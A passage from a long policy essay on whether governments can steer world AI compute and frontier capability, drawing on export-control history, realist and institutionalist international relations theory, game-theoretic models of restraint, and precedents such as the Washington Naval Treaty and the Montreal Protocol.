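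Controls can also lead countries that aren't their targets to look for substitutes. The United States has extended its controls from chips to models, and in June 2026 it required a licence before two of Anthropic's models could go to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). A foreign government that saw this has a reason to want a model that Washington can't switch off. Customers who leave may be slow to return. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) reports that the American share of one space-related market has recovered only partly, to about 50%, and credits the recovery to other policies.

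The Cairo Review's mid-2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes the broadest case against the controls. It puts the damage to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars, on top of the cost of China's mineral restrictions, and predicts that the pressure on Chinese developers will ease as domestic chips become available. It also argues that the controls prevent an international safety regime, because such a regime would need China, and that a race for decisive advantage could tempt the US or China to attack data centres, or Beijing to move against Taiwan.

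The essay gives no method for its estimate of the industry's losses. It claims that they will harm research for a decade, but according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a study of thirty firms by CSIS, a Washington research institute, found no negative effect on innovation. The prediction about domestic chips depends on how quickly Chinese factories improve. The argument about safety could be right even if they improve slowly, because controls could hold China back and still make agreement harder.

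### What states need besides chips

The political scientist Michael Horowitz gives a reason to doubt that controlling an input gives lasting control of a technology. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how far an armed force must reorganise to use it. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies did more to build their forces around it. Suicide bombing costs little, yet some established armed groups never adopted it. The theory implies that chip controls make AI more expensive to adopt but don't change how much reorganisation it requires. They should therefore stop poor states more easily than states that can afford the extra expense, such as China.

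Jeffrey Ding, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), argues that a general-purpose technology such as electricity gives a country an advantage when many industries adopt it. That takes decades and a large supply of ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools across its industries. On this theory, having the best AI model first matters less than wide adoption, so withholding a few top chips would achieve little, but a shortage severe enough to keep ordinary firms from running AI would matter a great deal.

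Analysts disagree about which country this favours. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in deployment, but Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them.

### CoCom

The longest test of technology denial is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it to restrict sales of computers, telecommunications equipment, machine tools and other goods to the Soviet bloc.

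CoCom's export controls were widely evaded. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB officers were working to acquire foreign technology. That decade, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with milling equipment that made its submarine propellers quieter. The US Defense Department calculated that such acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

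Historians and officials disagree about how much CoCom achieved. In 1978 the Pentagon official who ran the controls estimated that they had contributed to a lead of two to five years in electronics. Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet acquisition of Western technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, say that CoCom worked for practical purposes despite poor enforcement. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites Levin, Hsu and Cho's *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (2023), which summarises historical studies that found no "substantial evidence" of a significant effect on Soviet technology.

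The Soviet Union made poor use of the technology it obtained, so it might have fallen behind even without an embargo. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all trying to get the same IBM computer. Managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk a new process.

What CoCom implies for China thus depends on whether Chinese firms absorb technology better than Soviet firms did. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that they do, citing solar panels, batteries and telecommunications. The Hoover Institution, which published the study by Levin and colleagues, sees organisational problems in China similar to the Soviet ones. China's industrial record favours the first view, but lithography is more concentrated than most of what CoCom tried to control, which may make it easier to restrict. CoCom is evidence about holding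 one rival back, and nobody claims that it reduced the number of computers in the world.

### The supply-chain view's reply

Defenders of controls can accept much of this and still argue that delay is the aim. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2024 of democracies gaining a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one" (quoted in The Cairo Review). Pilz and colleagues explain that the leading developers encounter a dangerous ability first, so society can use the delay to prepare defences before others reach it. In the eightfold example, others would take three years to reach it. But delaying followers doesn't slow the leader's progress at the frontier.

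A lasting gap in hardware can also compound. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that better algorithms double effective compute about every eight months. If hardware price performance also keeps doubling every two years, a developer with access to both gets four times as much effective compute from the same budget each year. A follower limited to old chips gets only 2.8 times as much. A lead that starts at eight to one then grows to 32 to one after four years, and the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level rises from 24 months to 40. The leader may widen the gap further by spending more or by using its models to speed up research. These figures hold only if controls keep the follower from getting any better chips. If the chips it can make, buy or rent improve as fast as everyone else's, even from a lower level, the lead stops growing.

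## The view that competition between states leaves no one in charge

The dispute over export controls concerns what happens after a government withholds chips. Structural realists, a school of international relations theorists, would expect a problem before that point, because a government might be able to slow the growth of compute or capability and still never choose to. It competes with other governments, no higher authority can guarantee its safety, and it expects to suffer for any restraint that its rivals don't match. On this view, the world's total compute and capability result from many governments and firms each protecting themselves, and may reach levels that none of them wanted.

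### Waltz's comparison with a market

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz founded the school with *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He wanted to explain why states with different rulers, religions and forms of government have behaved so similarly over the centuries, and he looked for the cause in the structure of the system of states.

Waltz thought that structure consists mainly of anarchy and the distribution of capabilities. Under anarchy, no higher authority protects states, so each relies on its own strength and whatever allies it can find, which Waltz called self-help. The distribution of capabilities is how states compare in population, territory, resources, wealth, military strength and political competence. Anarchy persists over centuries, but the distribution changes, and Waltz thought a world with two great powers worked differently from a world with five.

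Waltz compared the system of states with a market. When a market has many small firms, no one plans or controls the price. Each firm tries to stay in business, and their separate decisions produce a price that all of them must accept. In his theory, states want at least to survive. Those that neglect their strength risk domination by others, so most copy whatever has worked. After Prussia defeated Austria and France, for example, other European armies imitated its general staff.

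Waltz also described how sensible choices can add up to a result that few people want. When shoppers expect a shortage, they would be better off as a group if they all bought less, but each can gain by stocking up early. Most do, and the shortage gets worse. Buyers of AI chips are in much the same position. A government may deliberately fund a national data centre because other countries are building theirs, and a company may deliberately order chips two years ahead of its competitors. Together, such decisions determine the world's total compute without anyone having chosen that total.

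With no authority above them, states find it hard to agree even when both would gain. Waltz argued that if a joint gain splits two to one, the state with the smaller share has to consider whether the other will use its extra strength against it. A cap on training compute might make both the United States and China safer, but China could reject a cap that froze its present disadvantage, and the United States could reject one that let China catch up.

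Waltz conceded in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that a theory no longer applies if the conditions it assumes have changed. But he counted new weapons, even nuclear ones, as changes within the system, because states still had to look after themselves. By that standard, AI could greatly alter which states are strong without invalidating the theory, unless an AI system were so powerful that its owner could rule all other states, which would end anarchy.

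### A market with few firms

A price is beyond everyone's control only if there are many sellers. In an oligopoly, a market with a few large firms, each firm knows that its output affects the total. Waltz himself compared the great powers to oligopolists and thought they could sometimes manage common problems together.

In 1838 the French economist Augustin Cournot modelled such a market. Suppose that n firms have the same constant cost per unit, that each chooses its output given what the others make, and that the price falls in a straight line as total output rises. If one firm cuts its output by one unit, the others profit by replacing part of it. Together they add:

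(n − 1)/n

If one of two firms makes a cut, the other replaces half of it. With five firms, the others replace four fifths, and with a hundred, 99%. The fraction replaced is the leakage in the earlier formula for a cut in world compute.

The market for AI compute is closer to the first of these cases than to the last, because most of the world's stock is in the United States and belongs to a few American companies. The American government is therefore in a very different position from a small firm that can't affect the market price. Waltz's comparison explains why nobody plans the world total, but it doesn't show that nobody could change it.

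States may also respond to one another differently from Cournot's firms. A firm expands when its rival cuts back, because the price has risen. A government that builds data centres out of fear may instead build less when its rival slows down, which would make leakage negative, while one that hopes to overtake its rival would speed up. The effect of one state's restraint therefore depends partly on whether the other is driven by fear or ambition, which can be hard to tell from outside.

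### The security dilemma

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) explains how fear can push states into a race even when they would all prefer to be left alone. In a security dilemma, the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. The others respond in kind, and all of them may end up worse off. Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on two variables.

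One is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Jervis proposed a test based on cost: offence has the advantage if a state must spend more than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar that a rival spends on attack. The other is whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. A fortress cannot march on a neighbour, so building one alarms nobody, but a tank division can defend a border or cross it. The two variables give four situations:

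| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Most dangerous: states that want only safety still threaten each other | The dilemma remains, but states can often be safe at the same time |
| **Preparations look different** | Attack may pay, but peaceful states can recognise one another and get warning of an aggressor | Safest: states can defend themselves without alarming others |

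AI seems to favour attack over defence and to make preparations for the two hard to tell apart. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, argues that in many areas of AI, offensive capabilities such as cyberattacks and persuasive misinformation can be easier to develop and deploy than defences. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) likens AI to enabling technologies such as electricity and the combustion engine more than to a specific weapon. A government that sees its rival train a larger model learns little about the rival's intentions, because the same model could help a hospital or an air force.

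The evidence on whether AI favours attackers is weaker than the evidence on whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. An advantage in hacking or propaganda doesn't mean that a lead in AI would let one great power disarm another. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines can feel fairly safe with a somewhat weaker model, unless it believes that AI could help find them.

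### Two games

A simple game shows why a state that would prefer mutual restraint can still do better by racing. States A and B each decide whether to hold back or race. The numbers rank the outcomes for each state from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing gets A 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races, so A does better by racing whatever B does. The same reasoning applies to B. In this prisoners' dilemma, both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

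Suppose that two states, A and B, each add 30 units of compute a year if they race and 10 if they hold back. Both race, so the world gains 60 units a year, though both would have preferred 20. If A alone held back, the world would gain 40, because B would not add more to make up the difference (there is no leakage). So A can lower the total, but doing so alone would give A its worst result.

Now suppose both governments conclude that an unmatched lead is worth less than mutual restraint, perhaps because they doubt that even the winner could control what it had built. The 4 and the 3 change places:

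| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. Mutual restraint is now stable, because a state that abandons it falls from 4 to 3, but so is mutual racing, because a state that stops alone falls from 2 to 1. Each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

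If the payoffs measure how much each result is worth, and don't merely rank them, one can work out how confident A needs to be. Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will hold back. Holding back gives A an average of 4p + (1 − p), and racing gives it 3p + 2(1 − p). Holding back is better when p is above one half. More generally, if s is A's payoff from holding back while B races, A should hold back when:

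p > (2 − s)/(3 − s)

Jervis's first variable affects s. If good defences make falling behind tolerable and s rises to 1.5, A needs to be only about 33% sure that B will hold back. If falling behind could mean defeat and s is −4, A needs to be about 86% sure.

Verification helps in the stag hunt because it raises p. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, points out that countries might refuse to regulate their companies unless they can see rivals behaving similarly. Verification is not enough in the prisoners' dilemma, where A would race even if it were certain that B was holding back. An agreement there would also need penalties or the prospect of repeated dealings. For verification to be enough, both governments must see the game as a stag hunt. If B still has the payoffs of the prisoners' dilemma, it races whatever A does, and A does best to race as well.

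### Dafoe on selection

These games assume that each government can choose. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that over long periods the choices of individual governments may matter less than they seem to. Laws, tastes and accidents influence which technologies a society takes up. But societies whose technologies bring wealth or military strength tend to conquer others, outgrow them or attract imitators. Powerful technologies therefore spread even if many of the people involved don't want them to. Dafoe called this mechanism military-economic adaptationism.

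He claimed only that competition narrows the range of technologies that last across many societies and long periods. People in a single laboratory have far more room for choice over a few years, and researchers who study such cases are often right to stress politics and culture. The narrowing also depends on how strong the competition is. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearms for about two centuries, while internal peace and near-isolation protected it. American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, and within a few decades it had a modern army and navy.

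The argument is strongest as a claim that the world will eventually have very capable AI. It has little bearing on whether that happens in 2028 or 2033. A government that delayed such systems by five years would have steered frontier capability in the sense used here, and Dafoe's argument could still be right. Competition also selects for strong states, and building the largest possible model may not make a state stronger. If some kinds of AI weakened the states that built them, competition would eventually work against those kinds, though perhaps only after they had done great damage.

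### Koonin's three constraints

*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, reaches a similar conclusion on practical grounds. Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary of the US Department of Energy, accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, for example in hiring or medicine. But he thinks no jurisdiction can by itself constrain the world's ability to develop more capable systems, and he gives three reasons.

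The first problem is verification. Nuclear programmes need enrichment plants and reactors that inspectors can visit and satellites can detect. Biological weapons leave fewer traces, but companies that synthesise DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, and a state that vaccinated its own people before an attack might give itself away. AI leaves no comparable evidence, according to Koonin. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on rented computers looks the same from outside as forecasting the weather.

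His argument is more convincing for small models than for frontier models. Frontier models are much larger than his example, and the data centres that train them are hard to hide, as Sastry and colleagues argued. His claim that a bedroom can serve as a laboratory doesn't apply to projects of that size. But officials who find such a data centre still can't see from outside what it is training, so that part of his argument holds at any scale.

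Koonin's second reason is self-interest. He argues that states tend to keep agreements only while doing so requires little sacrifice, and he cites the gap between states' climate promises and their actual emissions. Limits on AI would be harder to keep, because a state that complied would give up military strength as well as income. The burden would also be uneven, because outsiders could see whether an open democracy was complying but would have to take a secretive state's word for it.

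The third reason is AI's beneficial uses. For most countries, going without nuclear weapons was only an abstract loss. Going without better AI could mean slower drug development, worse diagnoses and lower harvests, so doctors, farmers and software developers would have reason to oppose a lasting limit. Many Americans object to AI, but Koonin thinks they mostly complain about its energy use and its role in hiring, policing and the media. He sees little demand for the United States to give up its place at the frontier.

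His recommendations include giving a government body access to laboratories' internal safety records, building defences against misuse, and making narrow agreements on issues such as AI attacks on nuclear command systems. He also wants the United States to keep its lead, which in the first game means racing. That may be good advice for one government acting alone, but if Beijing follows it too, both end up in the bottom right of the table.

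The assumption that states are rivals doesn't by itself determine what they should do. Koonin mentions a companion paper in which the historian Niall Ferguson also starts from a dangerous race between the superpowers, and concludes that Washington and Beijing should move quickly to détente and AI arms control.

### Whether anarchy requires rivalry

Alexander Wendt, in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), accepted that no authority stands above states but denied that this alone makes them rivals. States learn whom to fear from how others have treated them. During the Cold War, British missiles could have destroyed American cities just as Soviet ones could, but the United States did not fear them in the same way. Wendt concluded that self-help, in which each state relies on itself for security, is a practice that states have built up by acting on their suspicions and could in principle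 change. He cited Mikhail Gorbachev's conciliatory policy in the late 1980s as an attempt to change it.

The pattern carries over to AI, since the United States restricts China's access to chips but does not treat British AI research as a threat. Some of those who talk of a race also seem to have an interest in it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, cites OpenAI's March 2025 submission on the US government's AI plans, in which the company warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google, in its submission, described a global competition whose outcome would depend on policy decisions. Both companies stood to gain from lighter regulation. Their interest doesn't prove the rivalry false, however, and Wendt recognised that one aggressive state can force peaceful ones into self-help. His argument implies that Washington and Beijing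 could be in a stag hunt, but they would still have to build the trust it requires.

### Divisions inside a state

Structural realism treats each state as a single actor. Waltz defended this simplification by comparing it to how economists explain prices without describing the inside of each firm. The defence is weaker when there are only a few large players, because a change inside one of them can change the total.

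American policy has changed several times, but the country's position has changed little. After President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, Koonin recounts, senior economic advisers argued that companies should show that frontier models are safe before releasing them. Trump withdrew an ambitious draft order on oversight, and in June 2026 he issued a milder one that set up voluntary evaluations and ruled out mandatory licensing. That month his government also required an export licence for two of Anthropic's models. The Treasury and Commerce departments were also in dispute that year.

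The decision to let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds is even harder to explain as a single state guarding its lead, though some officials may have hoped to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. Domestic politics therefore explains much about oversight and trade that the structure of the international system does not. But none of these changes was an attempt to slow American development overall, and in that respect American policy has been what Waltz's theory would predict.

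### Whether a race justifies dropping regulation

Politicians often conclude that a country should remove safety rules to win the race. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that the country might otherwise lose to China. The ban did not become law. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first. He still rejects the three premises that the security case for removing the rules depends on, which are that leads last, that regulation slows developers substantially, and that the extra speed makes a country safer on balance.

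Abiri disputes the first premise by citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That comparison dates from early 2025 and uses one kind of measure, and Fogelson and colleagues showed that a gap can close on one measure while it widens on another. If rivals catch up quickly, a leader that slowed down would also soon lose its place, although it could presumably recover just as fast. On the second premise, Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. He notes that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, so it is uncertain how far the finding extends to AI.

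His third objection is the strongest. A government that gives up oversight exposes its own population to cyberattacks, to biological weapons made with AI's help, and eventually to systems that nobody can control, whichever country is ahead. Rules against these harms can therefore be worth having even if no rival adopts them. In the game, safety testing that delays a developer by a few weeks is compatible with racing.

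Abiri's argument shows that competition is a poor reason to abolish testing or incident reporting. It gives much less reason to think that a state would accept a cap on its total compute while its rivals' compute grew, because the purpose of a cap is to slow development.

### Evidence that would count against the view

A clear counterexample would be a major government that imposed a binding limit on its own developers and kept it for several years while rivals went ahead. The United States would be the most informative case, because it could lower the world total most by acting alone. A pause of a few weeks would be very weak evidence, since it would barely reduce a country's relative strength. The many countries that build no frontier models are not examples of restraint either, because most of them can buy or download what others make.

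An agreement that states kept after it began to require large sacrifices would also count against the view. This test is fair only if someone estimates the sacrifices in advance. If observers infer that a sacrifice was small merely because states kept the agreement, Koonin's claim that states comply only when they sacrifice little becomes impossible to refute.

Rivalry between states may also have little to do with the growth of compute. If American companies buy chips according to expected sales and available finance, and their orders hardly change when Chinese developers gain or lose ground, then competition between firms explains most of the total. No one would be in charge of the total in that case either, but firms, unlike states, have a government above them. That government could limit their purchases by law if it was willing to accept losing strength relative to other states.

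## The view that the leading powers could steer together

A government that limits its own developers loses ground only if its rivals don't limit theirs. If the main rival accepts the same limit, each gives up less relative strength and the world total falls further. For this reason, some theorists who accept that no state can steer alone think a small group of states could. Waltz himself made part of this case in the last chapter of *Theory of International Politics*, on the management of international affairs.

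### Waltz on management by a few

Waltz wrote that problems such as pollution and the spread of nuclear weapons require worldwide solutions, but that needing a world agency doesn't create one. Only very capable states can do such work. A small state can change little and benefits anyway if others act, so it has little reason to contribute. A great power can change the result on its own, and it has so much at stake in the international system that it may gain even after contributing most of what is needed. Waltz thought great powers were more likely to do this work when there were few of them and they were much more powerful than other states. He preferred two to any larger number, partly because two powers can watch each other closely and neither can leave the job to a third.

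AI is concentrated enough for the argument to apply. A chart by Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. Their shares of the world's chips are far less equal. Chinese companies own just over 5% by computing power, though Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of compute at about 11% by electrical power. The figures probably differ because Chinese companies' chips do less computing per watt. The forecast assumes that in 2031 China will have 15%, Europe 5% and other countries outside the United States 11%, which leaves about 69% for the United States.

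China's own compute adds little to a joint cut. In the earlier example, an American cut of a quarter, with 20% leakage, lowered the world total by 14.4%. If China also cut a quarter of its 5% share and leakage stayed the same, the total would fall by 15.4%. But China is the country most likely to offset an American cut. If its participation lowered leakage to 5%, the total would fall by 18.3%. China's participation would matter more for frontier capability, because after a joint pause the nearest follower would be further behind and have far less compute. The two governments would still have to stop other buyers from taking the chips they gave up, probably by limiting production. For that they would need the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

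Chatham House, a British research institute, accepts that the United States and China dominate AI but doubts that either will agree to enforceable limits now. It argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China can't accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. It expects lasting cooperation only after a crisis makes inaction clearly worse than coordination.

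The American half of this argument is the weaker one, because Washington could use a treaty to restrain Chinese developers, which it can't do with a domestic law. The Chinese half depends on what a treaty would limit, since inspectors might be able to count chips without seeing any model weights. But Chatham House also points out that private companies make most of the important decisions outside China's state-directed laboratories. The great powers Waltz described could order their own navies to stop building ships, whereas an American president would have to bind several rich companies that prefer to expand.

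### Keohane on institutions

Two governments that both want restraint can still fail to achieve it. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane examined how states might overcome this problem. The United States had led the creation of rules for trade and money after the Second World War, and Keohane asked whether such cooperation could outlast American dominance. He assumed, as realists do, that governments pursue their own interests, and argued that these interests could lead them to keep cooperating.

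His analysis starts from the prisoners' dilemma, with the same payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 as in the first game above. But governments meet repeatedly, and can stop cooperating when they discover that a partner has broken an agreement. It also helps that there are only a few powerful states, because they can monitor and respond to one another. In a large group, each member can reason that nobody will notice if it doesn't contribute.

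Institutions make this easier by supplying information. Keohane compares the problem to the market for used cars, where buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones and so offer a low price for all of them. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, and trades that would have benefited both sides don't happen. A dealer with a reputation to protect can solve this. Two governments can likewise miss a good agreement because neither can tell whether the other means to keep it. An institution helps them judge each other's intentions by setting common rules, collecting reports and bringing the same officials together every few months.

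An institution can also reserve benefits for its members. Keohane gives the example of the International Energy Agency, where only members are entitled to oil under the emergency sharing arrangements. An AI agreement could similarly offer advanced chips only to countries that joined. However, Keohane warns that cooperation among members need not be good for the world, and that some arrangements, such as cartels, exist to impose costs on outsiders. A limit agreed by the US and China might reduce a shared danger while locking every other country into dependence.

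### What the repeated game requires

The repeated game shows how patient the two governments must be to keep holding back. Suppose both hold back until one cheats, and then both race forever. The discount factor, δ, is the value a government places on a payoff in the next round, as a fraction of the same payoff today. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next round is worth 9 now. A government with a low δ may be impatient, or it may doubt that the relationship will last.

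Holding back earns 3 in every round. Cheating earns 4 once and 2 in every later round. Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating when:

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. The economics paper *Triggering Inspections* uses the same inequality, with letters instead of numbers for the payoffs, to describe when firms keep to a price-fixing cartel.

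That calculation assumes that the other side discovers the cheating after one round. If discovery takes k rounds, the cheater earns 4 in each of them before its payoff falls to 2, and the condition becomes:

δ^k ≥ 0.5

| Rounds before discovery (k) | Lowest discount factor at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

For a government to keep the agreement, the other side must be able to discover cheating within the time it takes for a delayed payoff to lose half its value to that government. A government that values next year's payoff at 70% of this year's will keep the agreement if discovery takes less than about 23 months. At 40%, the limit is about nine months.

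Measurement therefore has to be fast as well as accurate. An exact count of the world's chips that appears two years late could deter less than a rougher count every quarter. But a rough count can also produce false alarms, and under the rule used here a single false alarm starts a permanent race. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, listed the ability to tell cooperation from defection among the factors that affect whether states cooperate. Governments can reduce the harm from mistakes by retaliating for only a limited time, though a shorter punishment also deters less. One such strategy is tit for tat, in which a player copies the other's previous move.

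The threshold of 0.5 comes from the four payoffs. If T is the payoff from cheating, R from mutual restraint and P from mutual racing, the general condition is:

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

If secret racing were worth 6 instead of 4, the right-hand side would rise to 0.75, and four unseen rounds would require a discount factor of about 0.93. AI may be closer to this case, because a hidden lead could help a developer build the next model sooner. If a lead could become so large that the other side could not retaliate, later rounds would no longer deter cheating, and the agreement would have to prevent cheating altogether.

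### Four attempts to limit a total

States have tried to limit other totals. The figures for ships, warheads and chemicals are rounded, and the last row is based on political scientist Jeff Colgan's 2014 study of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC).

| Attempt | Before and after | Producers | Visibility | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships and battlecruisers of the three largest navies: 3.3 million tons, counting ships being built or planned, to 1.4 million | Five signatories with most of the world's large warships | High for ships, lower for their exact weight | Cruisers, submarines and aircraft |
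| US-Soviet warhead cuts, from 1987 | More than 60,000 warheads in 1986 to fewer than 11,000 | Two states with over 95% of the 1986 total | High for missile silos, low for stored warheads | Other weapons, only in part |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Output of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs): about a million tonnes a year to nearly zero by 2010 | Roughly twenty countries, with a few large companies | Moderate, through company reports and air samples | Good ones for most uses |
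| OPEC quotas, from 1982 | Members' output grew at almost the same rate before and after they joined | Twelve members with 41% of world output in 2009 | Fairly high, through monthly estimates | Oil from other countries |

The naval treaty stopped an expensive race in the ships it covered. It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of 5:5:3 for the three largest navies. It had no inspectors, but battleships were hard to hide because they took years to build in shipyards that foreign attachés knew about. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed in cruisers until a further treaty in 1930. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. A handful of states therefore held down the total tonnage of battleships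 and battlecruisers for about fourteen years, though some of the competition moved to cruisers.

The first nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union froze missile launchers from 1972 but did not limit warheads. Both countries put more warheads on each missile, and the total number of warheads kept rising. It fell steeply only after 1986. Treaties account for part of that fall, but the Cold War was also ending, and in 1991 the two presidents withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements. Leakage was very small because both governments by then wanted fewer warheads and no third country built enough to replace those removed.

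CFC emissions were harder to monitor, but a ban on CFCs was otherwise easier to sustain. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch. Companies could sell other refrigerants, so countries could give up CFCs and keep their refrigerators. Emissions of one banned CFC began rising in about 2012, but scientists didn't report the increase until 2018. Later work traced much of it to eastern China. The protocol survived and the emissions fell again, probably because there was little to gain by cheating. The general condition allows a long delay in detection in such cases.

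OPEC looks like the opposite case, in which outsiders could see the cheating and members cheated anyway. Colgan found that OPEC as a whole exceeded its quotas 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009, and that its nine main members produced an average of 10% more than their quotas. Changes in quotas explained at most 1.8% of the monthly changes in their output. Members used up their reserves more slowly than non-members, but the difference lost statistical significance once he accounted for reserve size, investment risk and other factors. He concluded that OPEC is mainly a political club whose members gain prestige from its reputation as a cartel.

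His conclusion is open to dispute. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations calls the cheating test weak, because OPEC could set quotas low expecting members to exceed them, but finds the test of monthly changes more persuasive. After reviewing the literature in *Competition in Global Oil Markets*, Morriss concludes instead that OPEC's members have restricted output together for decades. Colgan himself allows that Saudi Arabia may have market power of its own. His study also predates 2020, when OPEC, Russia and other producers agreed to cut output by almost ten million barrels a day and largely did so. But demand had just collapsed in the pandemic, so many of them would have had to pump less anyway.

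Like warships and warheads, AI compute has few producers, and the chip supply chain is more concentrated than shipbuilding ever was. Large data centres are easy to see, as shipyards were, but what runs inside them is much harder to see, and frontier capability is less visible than any of the four quantities in the table. Better algorithms can partly replace chips, so a limit on compute could push competition into research, much as the naval treaty pushed it into cruisers. AI has no substitute comparable to the refrigerants that replaced CFCs. Governments and firms also want more compute for its commercial value, much as oil producers want to sell more oil. The naval treaty is therefore the nearest precedent, and it suggests that a limit could hold for some years if governments covered the obvious substitutes and China accepted its share.

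The powers would find it hard to agree on their shares. Japan accepted 60% of the American tonnage, and many of its naval officers resented even that. A freeze on present holdings would leave China with between a fourteenth and a sixth as much compute as the United States, depending on whether compute is measured by computing power or electricity. If China insisted on room to grow, the United States would have to accept a change in their relative strength.

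### Promises when power is shifting

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why such a change can defeat an agreement even when both sides know everything about each other's forces. The rising state can promise not to use its future advantage, but nothing will hold it to that promise later. The declining state knows this and may prefer to fight while it is still ahead. Fearon called this a commitment problem.

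A small example shows how it works. Two states divide benefits worth 100 a year. The declining state would have a 70% chance of winning everything in a conflict now but only 40% from next year onwards, and conflict costs each side the equivalent of 10 a year. Fighting now is worth 70 − 10, or 60 a year, to the declining state. From next year the rising state could expect 60 − 10, or 50 a year, from fighting, so it will accept no less than 50 and the declining state can keep at most 50. Even if the rising state gives up the whole 100 this year, the declining state does better by fighting now when:

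60 > 100(1 − δ) + 50δ

This holds when δ is above 0.8. In the repeated game patience helped to preserve restraint, but here it gives the declining state more reason to act early. In AI, a government that expects to lose its lead could act early without going to war, by refusing a limit, tightening export controls or racing for an advantage that its rival could never undo. Detecting cheating faster doesn't help, because nobody has cheated yet.

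Supporters of joint limits can reply that the danger depends on how fast power shifts, which an agreement on compute would partly control. If the declining state's chance of winning fell from 70% to no less than 50%, it could keep at least 60 a year in the best settlement and would have no reason to fight, however patient it was. The largest such fall, 20 points, equals the two sides' combined costs of conflict. A treaty could let China's share rise in small steps, each conditional on compliance with the last. Each side could also respond to a breach by withholding something the other needs, with the United States cutting off chip technology it controls and China cutting off refined rare earths.

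The reply works better for compute than for capability. Governments can schedule chip deliveries, but not a discovery that suddenly makes one country's existing chips far more useful. Leaving an AI agreement could also be quicker than leaving a naval one. The Washington treaty required two years' notice, when a battleship took about three or four years to build. A developer that already had the chips could start a forbidden training run within weeks, so a notice period would protect the other side only if the treaty limited the number of chips as well as their use.

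## Whether the quantities can be measured well enough to steer

All four views assume that someone can tell whether a quantity has changed. A measurement is good enough for steering if its error is smaller than the change a policy aims to make. Earlier examples suggest how large such changes might be. Taking a quarter of American compute out of use would lower the world total by about 14%, and cutting TSMC's AI output by a third would leave the world's stock about a fifth smaller after a year than it would otherwise have been.

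### Counting chips from company accounts

Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips, so analysts estimate their number from sales revenue. Epoch AI takes Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing products, splits it between chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides each model's share by its estimated average price. Any error in the price carries over to the count. A billion dollars of sales means 40,000 chips at $25,000 each but about 33,000 at $30,000, and published estimates of the H100's price have ranged from $20,000 to $40,000.

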